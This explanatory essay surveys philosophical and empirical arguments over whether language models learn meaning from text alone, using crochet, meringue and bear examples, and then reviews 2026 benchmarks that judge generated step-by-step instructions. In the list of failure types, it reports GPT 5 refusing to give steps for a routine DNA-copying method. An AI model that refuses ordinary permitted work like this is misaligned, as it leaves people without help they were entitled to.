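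Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Marks on a page have no meaning of their own and could belong to any number of possible languages. Conventions give them their usual meanings, but a word's meaning still depends on which conventions the speaker is following. "Boot", for example, is footwear in Canada and can be part of a car in Britain. Similarly, "dc" in a British crochet pattern names the stitch that Americans call single crochet, but in an American pattern it names a taller one. When a human designer writes "dc", there is a fact about which stitch the pattern calls for. If a chatbot writes it and nothing in the conversation settles which stitch is meant, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument implies that there is no such fact.

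The intentions need not be conscious. On their account, a speaker has implicit beliefs about words if her mind contains representations that correspond to what the words stand for, and an implicit intention if those representations explain what she says. They give several reasons for thinking that models have neither:

- Splitting text into tokens throws away information about which pieces carry meaning.
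- The network handles numbers in the same way whether they encode sentences, proteins or the brain activity of a fish.
- Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it acquired would be about tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind is meant. That is true only of the list of numbers a network starts from. Its layers then mix in information from the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different lists in texts about caves and texts about cricket. They also describe training as prediction "from start to finish", which leaves out the rewards for whole answers. Neither correction refutes their main point, because different numbers could still fail to be about anything. Other philosophers reply that a model can inherit the meanings of words from the community whose text it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer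 that borrowing a word's meaning requires an intention to borrow it.

### Pictures, ratings and running code

Bender and Koller aimed their argument at systems trained only to predict text, and people who cite it often leave out its limits. They allow that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from examples labeled with how two pieces of text are related, such as whether one follows from the other. A model could also conceivably learn meaning from data that include more than form, such as photographs paired with text or records of whether a conversation succeeded, to the extent that the data reflect what people intended.

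Even plain text poses some difficulty for Bender and Koller's argument. Colleagues pointed out that the Java code on GitHub contains unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests, which they counted as partial grounding. It is not obvious why developers would have to do this, since a model gets a lower loss if it correctly predicts the value in a unit test, so ordinary training already favours working out what the code does. Crochet patterns similarly give stitch totals at the ends of their rounds, and many people report on forums how a recipe turned out. Real chatbots' training data include such text, which the thought experiment excludes.

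In 2026, developers train chatbots on images, human ratings and the results of running code, as well as text. Whether the form-only view still applies to these chatbots depends on what its proponents think chatbots lack. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) take the strictest position in *Why machines do not understand*. They argue that written text keeps only a trace of its author's intentions, and that a camera and other sensors would not give a machine understanding, because understanding requires a will and consciousness, which they say mathematics cannot model.

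| Argument | What the model lacks | Could richer training supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A link between words and things outside language | Possibly, if the data reflect what people intended |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Intentions that settle what its words mean | Not human ratings, which only mark some outputs as correct |
| Landgrebe and Smith | A will and consciousness | No, in any machine |

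Bender and Koller's original argument therefore does not show that a current chatbot lacks meaning, because the chatbot's training no longer fits their second premise. The argument also leaves open how much meaning the extra training supplies. If someone rates a pattern without ever making the toy, the rating connects the pattern only to that reader's taste. When a program runs and returns an error message, the connection is much firmer, but it is only to how code behaves.

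### What later models said about the bear

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea as a prompt, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the request as a story in which a survivalist gives advice, and published the first five continuations. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear". They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities are associated with bears and sticks, but nothing that would help A.

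They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave a number, and all four were wrong. Bender and Koller argued that such problems were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in June 2020, a month before the conference, could do some sums with three-digit numbers, and it too was trained only to predict text. The linguist Christopher Potts told Quanta Magazine that he had tried GPT-3 on logic questions to expose it as a party trick, but had to admit to his research group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

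MakeUseOf's undated article *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness* reports ChatGPT's answer to a question about how to fight off a bear. The advice included staying calm, playing dead and, if that failed, fighting back with any available objects and aiming for the face. The writer gave the answer three out of ten because so little of it was about fighting. The question did not mention sticks or ask for a weapon, so this is not a repeat of the octopus test. Still, a person with two sticks could act on ChatGPT's answer, which was not true of GPT-2's.

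Sceptics reply that such improvements came from human intervention. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) recall testing the original GPT-3 in 2020 and counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. When Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on an improved version in 2022, it got four right. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, credits such improvements to about 40 contractors OpenAI had hired to label training examples, and says the company needed them because GPT-3 knew nothing about the real world.

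The suspicion is reasonable for prompts that had already appeared in print as failures. It can't explain good answers to questions that no contractor anticipated, so asking new questions would settle it. If the labelling did improve the model's answers in general, then by Bender and Koller's rules the model had learned from more than form. OpenAI had listed human feedback among the kinds of real-world grounding that GPT-3 lacked.

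Another defence is that a good answer does not prove understanding, because the reader supplies its meaning, as A did with "Cool idea, great job!" But the bear was supposed to be a case where a generous reading could not make the reply useful. Bender and Koller defended their view in a similar way when they discussed translation. If models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate accurately, they wrote, the surprising conclusion would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who treats every success this way can keep the thesis that models lack meaning, but has to give up the prediction that they will fail. Bender remains critical of the technology, and told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that she believed the shift towards chatbots was "a dead end".

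### Which errors the view predicts

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from chatbots. On their account, readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it "ersatz meaning". If the text says that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the reader assumes it is about the animal and comes away with a true belief. By the same reasoning, someone can bake a good cake by following a chatbot's recipe, even if the recipe is meaningless.

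In one of their thought experiments, they imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, training would produce the same weights, and the model would give the same outputs. They use this to argue that models do not respond to meaning. But if changing every meaning would leave every output the same, a lack of meaning cannot explain why ChatGPT's duck worked and its narwhal didn't.

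Others who hold this view do make predictions. Landgrebe and Smith expect models to do well on requests that resemble their training text and to invent things when that text contains little that is relevant. Models' trouble with CrochetPARADE's notation fits this prediction, but it is also consistent with the models understanding the patterns.

*Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) applies the form-only view to legal work. Mik attributes invented facts to training on word prediction and warns that fluent legal prose discourages lawyers from checking it. The warning also holds for recipes. Mik also predicted that language models would remain unable to do complex reasoning without understanding words, but models have since solved new mathematical problems and written correct proofs. Either they understand more than Mik thought, or complex reasoning requires less understanding than Mik assumed.

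### A strong version and a weak one

The claim that chatbots learn form without meaning has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, a model learns only surface patterns, such as which words tend to appear together, and nothing in it keeps track of the things the words describe. On the weak version, a model may keep track of a great deal, but its words still do not refer to anything, or it does not intend anything by them. Bender and Koller fall somewhere between the two, denying that models learn meaning but granting that they pick up a useful "reflection" of it from the text.

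Experiments can test the strong version, because it implies that a model should make mistakes when the familiar wording doesn't fit the facts. If a crocheter asks for a flat circle that starts with seven stitches instead of the usual six, the third round should have 21 stitches, but a model that has learned only surface patterns should tend to write the usual 18. Researchers can also look inside the network for a record of the stitch count and change it to see whether the crochet instructions change too.

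No stitch count can test the weak version, because whether the model answered 18 or 21, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the crocheter had supplied the meaning. Evidence from inside a model might bear on it, since they define implicit beliefs and intentions by internal representations that correspond to things and explain what a speaker says. But they also hold that a network's numbers could stand for anything, so they could accept that a model contains a reliable record of the stitches and still deny that the record is about stitches.

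## The views that text can teach meaning, fully or in part

Specialists are split over Bender and Koller's conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing said text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. Some of those who think text can teach meaning argue that a network can't predict text really well without modelling what the text is about. Others think training has given models only part of what a competent speaker knows, so a chatbot may correctly explain why egg whites foam and then lose track of which bowl they are in.

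### Predicting the murderer's name

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees that chatbots predict the next word but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from this. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he argued that a system has to understand the sentences so far to predict the next word, and has to be really intelligent to predict it really accurately. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he applied the same reasoning to human writers, who in his view draw on more or less everything they have learned when choosing a word that fits.

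In a conference talk reported by Buntz (2024) in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, Hinton also described how the prediction works. Early autocomplete programs counted phrases, so they offered "chips" after "fish and" because the three words often occur together. A neural network converts words into features, lets the features of different words interact, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. "Lion" and "tiger" share features such as being large, carnivorous and feline, so what a network learns from sentences about lions can also apply to tigers. Hinton built a tiny network of this kind in 1985, with about 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, as a theory of how people learn what words mean. He says of the whole process, "that is understanding". A critic can accept his description of the process and still deny that it is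 understanding, so his argument depends mostly on the claim that good prediction requires understanding.

The usual illustration of that claim comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a former student of Hinton's. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) is a transcript of his conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, on the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Sutskever described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces he will reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is the culprit's name.

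Suppose there are eight suspects. A model that can only narrow the next word down to their names can give each a probability of one eighth, for a loss of about 2.1. A model that also tracks who was in the house, who lied and who stood to inherit might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Grammar and style don't help pick the name, because the sentence reads equally well with any of the eight.

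Sutskever thinks the same is true of text in general, though less dramatically. What people write depends on what happened, what they believed and what they wanted, so he calls text "a projection of the world". A network that predicts text well, he argues, has therefore learned some representation of the process that produced it. He calls this a world model, a term that usually means an internal representation of a situation and how actions change it. The better the network predicts, he says, the higher the resolution of the model.

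In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, Sutskever granted that prediction is statistics, but said that to compress the statistics, a network has to understand what produces them. He means "compress" literally. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in less space. A token with predicted probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the training loss in different units. A token with a probability of 0.9 needs about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.05 needs about 4.3. Training a model to predict better therefore makes it a better compressor. Someone who knows that each round of a flat circle adds as many stitches as the first round had can store thousands of crochet patterns without their stitch totals.

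The argument extends to some things people learn by looking. Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue, because information about colour slowly leaks into what people write. He estimates that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and badly needs other sources, whereas a network can read trillions. He doubts that there is a fixed list of things text cannot teach, and expects that images mostly help networks learn them faster.

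### What text could teach about "whisk until stiff"

Meringue recipes often say "whisk until stiff", which tells a beginner very little. Other texts explain that the whites must be free of yolk, that they form soft peaks before stiff ones, and that a stiff peak stands up when the cook lifts the whisk. Some add that stiff whites stay in the bowl when the cook turns it upside down, or that whites whisked for too long turn grainy and leak water.

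Predicting such texts sometimes takes more than knowing which words go together. "Whisk" and "stiff" often appear near each other in recipes, but a forum post that begins "I got yolk in the whites and whisked for twenty minutes, but they" will probably continue with "never stiffened". A model that connects yolk with fat, and fat with a foam that won't form, will predict this better than one that has learned only that the two words occur together.

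Text is less useful for learning how the whisk drags or how the foam looks just before it spoils. But a chatbot only has to tell someone else when to stop whisking, and a written recipe can only use signs that cooks have managed to put into words. The greater risk is that cooks leave out facts they find too obvious to write down, such as that pizza sauce must be edible.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

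Bender and Koller's octopus fails because it has never connected "coconut" with coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Many words have meaning without it. "Justice" does not pick out an object. Nobody is king of San Francisco, but people can still work out that such a king would live in a grand part of the city.

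Even words for ordinary objects do not seem to get their meaning from a set of examples. Piantadosi and Hill imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that sprout wings and fly the letter to its destination. Readers recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them before. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. "Stamp" therefore depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. This view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, holds that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts.

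On this view, "stiff" gets its meaning in a recipe from its connections with whisking, air, peaks and collapse. If a model's internal states are connected in the way a baker's concepts are, the model has part of the meaning, and learning how the foam looks and feels would add to it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O, which enriched a concept that already had meaning. They accept that the octopus lacks parts of the role of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like, and that the models of 2022 lacked much of what people have, such as experience of how their own actions change their surroundings.

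Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach these roles because people's concepts produced the text. Astronomers could similarly work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill also point to a mathematical result. When a system has several quantities that change together, a record of just one of them over time can sometimes be enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. This shows that intuitions about thin evidence can be unreliable, but it doesn't show that text meets the conditions for such a reconstruction. Their example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is closer to the case of language. AlphaFold was never shown a zinc ion in training, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

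Critics reply that relations between words are not enough for meaning. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in people these relations come from using language to talk about reality, but that inside a machine they are only syntax. Calling them meaning, they write, is like defining flying as moving in the air and then jumping up and down to prove you can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a more precise objection using the word "and". Anyone who accepts "A and B" can infer A and infer B, and anyone who accepts both A and B can infer "A and B". An electrical component that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure but isn't about anything, so the structure alone doesn't determine what something is about.

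This objection is strongest for "and", whose structure is so simple that many things share it. Far fewer things fit the role of "egg white", which comes out of a shell, traps air when whisked, fails to foam if there is fat in the bowl, and sets in the oven. However detailed the role, a philosopher could still deny that the network's states are about eggs. But for someone following the recipe, it matters more whether the model's concepts are related to each other as eggs, fat and foam are. If they are, the model can work out instructions that succeed.

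### Words that refer through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the view that language models' words can refer to things in the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In their example, a student called Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. His word refers to Peano because he learned it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not refer to anyone, because the ants have no such connection to Peano.

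Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text used to train a model is like the sentence Luke read. The words in the training text have histories that link them to things in the world, whether or not the model can discover those histories. They imagine a man called Izzy who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to hold ordinary conversations through it. Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer to things he has never seen or touched.

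"Stiff" can refer in the same way. If a teenager who has never cracked an egg copies her grandmother's recipe, "stiff" in her copy refers to the stage that bakers mean, even if she couldn't tell it from the softer stage before it. If a chatbot belongs to the community that uses the word, "stiff" in its recipes refers to that stage too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether chatbots belong, but they think chatbots look more like members than ants do, because chatbots use language in fairly normal ways.

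Whether a model's words refer to anything depends largely on whether speakers must intend to use a word as others do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they must. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, since young children refer to things without any idea of what a linguistic community is. They leave open whether a model can have even such a slight intention. They also accept that a model trained on many communities' text may produce words with no definite reference, such as "dc" in a crochet pattern that could be British or American, but they think people's words have the same problem on a smaller scale.

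On this account, a model's words can easily refer to things, but that is little evidence of competence. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn how words relate to things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words are related to things. They say explicitly that a model could use words that refer while knowing nothing useful about the subject. Egg yolks don't stiffen when whisked, so a chatbot that told a cook to whisk them until stiff would, on this view, be giving bad advice about yolks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say instead that the cook was reading advice into meaningless marks.

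### Shortcuts to good predictions

Neither Piantadosi and Hill's theory nor Mandelkern and Linzen's guarantees that a particular model has learned how egg whites behave. Hinton and Sutskever claim that a model must learn such things to predict well. The main objection is that a model can also predict well by using shortcuts. It might name the right murderer because it has read a review that gave away the ending, or because the first suspect in a detective story is rarely guilty. BERT's good score on a reasoning test turned out to depend on such a shortcut.

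Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, bases his objection on his work as a statistician. In research meetings, he often mentions something he has thought about before that a colleague's problem brings to mind. He finds these shallow associations useful, sometimes more so than working on the problem directly. At other times he has to stop and reason step by step, which feels different and takes effort. He concludes that people can complete a conversation well while understanding it only shallowly, so training a machine to predict words does not force it to understand them.

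One reader noticed that Hinton asserts, without argument, that understanding is the only way to predict well. One could equally argue that ChatGPT predicts well without understanding, so understanding isn't necessary. Both arguments are circular. Another commenter, who works on natural language processing, defended Hinton, arguing that a program can't use pronouns or give sensible answers in a long conversation unless it keeps track of who did what to whom.

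Hinton's own evidence includes a riddle he gave GPT-4 on camera for CBS News. In the riddle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, because repainting those would waste resources. Hinton was asking for instructions, and the answer used a fact he had made up for the riddle. A model that had only learned that people make rooms white by painting them white would have told him to paint the yellow rooms too. But that advice would also have worked, and one riddle can't show how often a model uses the facts it is given.

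On the CEOInterviews page *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, Hinton makes the stronger claim that nobody can answer a question without understanding it. This is wrong for a single question, since a pocket calculator can answer 17 × 23. He is more convincing about a system that people can ask anything, because no list of stored answers, which covers only the questions its writers expected, could cover every question people will type into a chatbot.

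The best reply to the shortcut objection is that shortcuts eventually stop helping, and a model can then improve only by learning what they leave out. Training rewards this learning, but often weakly. Suppose that 90% of circle patterns begin with six stitches and 10% with seven, so the third round has 18 stitches in most patterns and 21 in the others. A model that ignores the first round can give "18" a probability of 0.9 and "21" a probability of 0.1, for an average loss of about 0.33 at that number. A model that triples the number in the first round could bring that loss close to zero. But in a pattern of 300 tokens, this would reduce the average loss per token by only about 0.001, and predicting the designer's headings slightly better could reduce it as much.

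A general skill can make up for this if it helps in many places. Multiplying small numbers also improves predictions in knitting patterns, invoices and scaled-up recipes, so the gains add up. This suggests that a model will learn a fact or skill that helps it predict many of the words people write, but will often not learn one that helps only in rare cases, even if it matters a lot to someone following a crochet pattern.

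### Understanding in parts

The second view starts from this unevenness. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) distinguish two abilities that usually go together in people. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which takes reasoning, world knowledge, a grasp of the situation under discussion, and a sense of what other people know and want. Both competences are abilities that researchers can test, so this distinction differs from Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning.

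Mahowald and colleagues separate language from thinking because of evidence from the human brain. Some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can hardly speak or follow a sentence but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems or play chess. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that a system good at language must be good at thinking, or that one bad at thinking must be bad at language.

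Woolner's narwhal pattern fits the distinction well. ChatGPT used the crochet shorthand correctly, which takes formal competence, but it failed to keep track of the situation and made one fin for two sides of the body. In a meringue recipe, a model would need reasoning to change the quantities from three eggs to five, world knowledge to warn against yolk in the bowl, and the ability to keep track of the situation to avoid using the same sugar twice. It would need a sense of the reader to explain "stiff" to someone who has never made meringue.

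Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were surprisingly good at formal competence but patchy at functional competence, for which they often needed special training or outside tools. Models later improved at mathematics, where developers could train them with automatic checks, which fits the claim that functional abilities need their own training. This also suggests that models will improve more slowly at tasks that lack such checks, like household repairs.

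Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a different reason for uneven understanding. He argues that to predict a text, a model has to infer what sort of person probably wrote it. He tested this on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. Nothing in the text identified the authors. He trained a small network on the encyclopedia and had it write new articles. Of these, 31% matched the first group's beliefs, 33% matched the second group's, and 36% fitted only the authors who believed both sets. The network had no consistent beliefs of its own, but it had learned to keep each article consistent with one kind of author.

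Real models do this less neatly. GPT-3 continued one of Andreas's prompts with a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but whose mother had always made it for her when she was a child. No author with consistent memories would write that. Andreas thinks such failures probably explain a large share of bad output. He also points out that a model doesn't start out committed to a particular author. Each randomly chosen token narrows down who could be writing, so an unlucky early word can lead the model to continue as a person with odd beliefs would. A chatbot capable of giving good advice about egg whites could then give bad advice because the text so far looks like the work of someone who doesn't bake.

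### Levels of understanding and narrow rules

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think of understanding as seeing connections. Based on what researchers have found inside models, they divide it into three levels, each involving a different kind of connection.

| Level | What the model connects | Example with egg whites |
|---|---|---|
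| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | "Stiff peaks" in English and whites beaten "en neige" (into snow) in French |
| State of the world | Facts about things, including how they change | These whites are now stiff, and the yolks are in the other bowl |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through one general rule | Fat stops the foam from forming, whether it comes from yolk, butter or a greasy bowl |

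A model could have the first level without the others. It might recognise a stiff foam in any language but lose track of which bowl contains it. In crochet, memorising the totals 6, 12, 18 and 24 gives a model some correct facts about circles, but the model reaches the principled level only when it can work out the totals from the size of the first round.

A model that learns a general rule may still keep narrower ones. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that models often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task. Anthropic's researchers found, for example, that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. A model could similarly have both a general rule for the stitches in a circle and a strong habit of writing 18 in the third round. Both give 18 for a circle that starts with six stitches, but when it starts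 with seven, the answer depends on which has more influence. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such understanding is very different from the human kind, and that whether models understand should not be treated as a yes-or-no question.

Sutskever has since moved closer to this position, at least about how models behave. In 2023 he said that the models already had many abilities and that the main obstacle was reliability, a point also reported in *AI Opener* (2023), NVIDIA's account of his conversation with Huang. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that good prediction brings full understanding, but it is compatible with training that brings models only part of the way to understanding.

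### What partial understanding has to predict

The claim that a model has "partial understanding" can be made to fit any result. If its instructions for a duck produce something that looks like a duck, a defender can say the model understands ducks, and if its narwhal comes out looking like a pellet, that narwhals belong to the part it doesn't understand. The opposing view can also be made to fit any result if its supporters explain away every success as mere form.

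To avoid this, defenders of the view have to say in advance which part is missing and where it will cause mistakes. An average score doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Suppose 80% of the circles in a test start with six stitches. A model that gets all of those right and all the others wrong scores 80%, and so does a model that gets 80% right whatever the starting number. The first appears to have memorised the usual totals, while the second appears to have a general rule that it sometimes applies badly.

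If a model has a general rule, it should do about as well with 7, 9 or 11 stitches as with 6, and it should stay accurate when the wording changes. If it can't keep track of quantities, it should make the same kind of mistake in recipes, crochet patterns and furniture assembly. If researchers have correctly identified the part of the network that applies a rule, disabling that part should cause errors in answers that need the rule and leave the others mostly intact. The view would be hard to defend if errors showed no such pattern, or if success depended so closely on familiar wording that general rules weren't needed to explain it.

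### Where the views disagree

*Agentic Large Language Models* credits the researcher Ellie Pavlick with arguing that the dispute is ultimately empirical, and that researchers should settle it by studying models' internal representations, not by thought experiments alone. This approach works for some parts of the dispute. The table compares the strong form-only view, which holds that models learn only surface patterns, with the two views that text can teach meaning.

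| Disputed point | Form only, strong version | Good prediction requires modelling | Partial understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models represent the situations they write about? | No | Yes, and better as prediction improves | In some tasks, often incompletely |
| Can meaning override familiar wording? | No | Yes, if the model predicts well enough | Yes, when a general rule outweighs a narrow habit |
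| Do errors come from missing understanding? | Yes | Some do, but fewer as prediction improves | Many do, in patterns that tests can identify |

The table has no column for the weak version of the form-only view because that view implies no predictions on the first two points. Its supporters would say that even an accurate record of the egg whites does not give "stiff" a meaning, but Piantadosi and Hill would count the record as part of the meaning. They define meaning by how internal states relate to each other.

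The third point is the hardest to settle, because people who understand a subject also make mistakes. Buntz reports that Hinton compares chatbots' inventions to the testimony of John Dean, a White House lawyer who described meetings to the Watergate investigators in good faith, without knowing that tapes existed. Hinton says some of those meetings never took place, yet Dean understood what a meeting was. A chatbot that leaves the sugar out of a meringue may likewise have lost track of the recipe, picked a wrong word by chance or copied a bad source, and the recipe looks the same in each case.

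## How often generated instructions contain serious errors

In two large tests from 2026, language models judged generated instructions by comparing each set with a published one. They found no serious error in 68% of the best model's instructions on one test and 92% on the other. Nobody followed the instructions, so the figures don't measure how often the instructions work, and the tests differ too much to compare directly.

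### Judging instructions without carrying them out

The surest way to test instructions is to follow them, as Woolner did with her narwhal. But this is impractical for a job like rewiring a house, and checking several thousand procedures would take several thousand trials, some of them dangerous. For most of these procedures, a program could not carry out the steps in a person's place.

Many earlier studies counted the words that a model's text shared with a correct version, but this is as poor a guide here as it was for crochet patterns. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method for making cake flour from the how-to site wikiHow. The cook measures a cup of all-purpose flour, replaces two tablespoons of it with cornstarch, and sifts the mixture five times. Writing "flour" instead of "cornstarch" would ruin the recipe but change only two words.

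Newer tests instead check for critical failures, such as a missing step, a harmful extra step, a contradiction or vagueness severe enough to make the instructions unusable. They ignore different wording, harmless additions and changes in order that still work. The judge is given the goal, a reference procedure and the model's version, and fails the model's version if it has even one critical failure. A model's score is the percentage of its procedures that pass.

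Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, failed the cake flour task. Its plan was to measure a cup of flour, sift it four or five times and store it in an airtight container, which would produce sifted all-purpose flour rather than cake flour. In the property sale described earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the 30-day wait. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5, given the same request and five-step limit, both included a waiting period.

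Comparing instructions with a reference lets a judge notice what is missing without knowing the subject, but it can also make the judge too strict. Rahmani and colleagues give their judge an example in which the reference recipe soaks red lentils for eight hours. They tell it to count a 30-minute soak as a critical failure, even though that recipe also simmers the lentils until soft. Red lentils soften quickly without soaking, so the dish would probably be fine.

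People also find it difficult to identify serious errors in instructions. When Chang and colleagues first asked people to mark critical failures, some marked every difference from the reference, while others missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With better training and a qualifying test, three selected annotators reached 0.59.

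### Seven thousand procedures from the web

Chang and colleagues built the test in *How2Everything* from 980,000 web tutorials on 14 topics. They used a language model to extract the steps, state each goal precisely and discard unsuitable material, such as instructions that depend on one company's website. This left 351,162 procedures, of which they set aside 7,000 for testing, 500 from each topic. The model being tested gets the goal, a list of materials and the number of steps, and must write exactly that many steps, each a single short sentence.

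To choose a judge, they compared five language models' verdicts on 200 procedures with the majority verdict of their three annotators. GPT 5 agreed with the majority 83.0% of the time, while each annotator agreed with the other two between 84.7% and 88.5% of the time. A smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate GPT 5's verdicts agreed with the annotators 80.5% of the time and produced the scores below.

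| Model | Procedures with no critical failure |
|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 30.2% |

Even for GPT 5, the judge found a critical failure in about a third of the procedures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. When the researchers used GPT 5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead, the commercial models came out in the same order, and no judge moved its own maker's model up in the ranking. But the scores changed a great deal. One version of Qwen3 8B scored 38.5% with the small judge, 32.6% with GPT 5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

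The small judge's mistakes also affect strong and weak models differently. It failed about 19% of the procedures that the annotators had passed, and passed about 20% of those they had failed. A strong model writes more good procedures than bad ones, so it loses more from the first kind of mistake than it gains from the second. At those rates, a score of 68% would correspond to a true figure of about 78%. This correction is only rough, because the rates can't be the same for every model. If they were, a model that wrote only bad procedures would still score about 20%, but the weakest models in the study scored below 1%.

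Chang and colleagues read a small sample of the failures and sorted them into types, without counting how many there were of each:

- The model leaves out a required action, such as the 30-day wait.
- It leaves out a time, quantity or temperature. One recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker said to cook them on low until the glaze thickened, but not for how long or whether to use the lid.
- It gives a wrong value for something important.
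- It includes an unsafe or impossible action.
- It contradicts itself. One procedure had the reader cut a board into five equal pieces and then put the largest on top.
- It refuses to answer. GPT 5 declined to give the steps for a routine method of copying DNA, which the judge counted as a failure.

Self-contradictions are the only errors that a reader who doesn't know the subject can always see. Unlike the other errors, a refusal doesn't harm anyone who needs the procedure to work, and it is little evidence of what the model knows.

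Longer procedures failed more often. For GPT 5, each extra step cut the odds of a pass by about 15%. If 75% of its five-step procedures on some topic passed, about 57% of its ten-step ones would. Each step is another chance to go wrong, so longer procedures would fail more often even if the model understood every step equally well. Pass rates also varied by topic. For Qwen3 8B, 60% of the procedures about education and jobs passed, but only 26% of the industrial ones did.

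The length limit may have caused some of the omissions. The reference procedures average about 97 tokens, much shorter than a typical chatbot answer, and a model allowed to write more might have mentioned the slow cooker's lid. The researchers imposed the limit because, in early experiments, padding a procedure without adding information could raise the score their judge gave it. The limit makes comparisons between models fairer, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often a chatbot's normal, longer instructions fail.

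### What training improved

Researchers can study how this ability develops in the Olmo models because their makers publish versions saved during training. Chang and colleagues tested these versions for both format and validity. After about 5% of its first training stage, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model wrote the wrong number of steps in only 2.4% of its answers, so its format had little left to improve. At that point, 13% of its procedures passed the validity test. This rose to 32% by the end of the stage and 42% after post-training.

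The model therefore learned what a procedure looks like well before it learned to write many that work. We would expect this order if form is easier to learn than meaning. But next-token prediction alone also produced the rise from 13% to 32%, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the form-only view, though not with the weak one.

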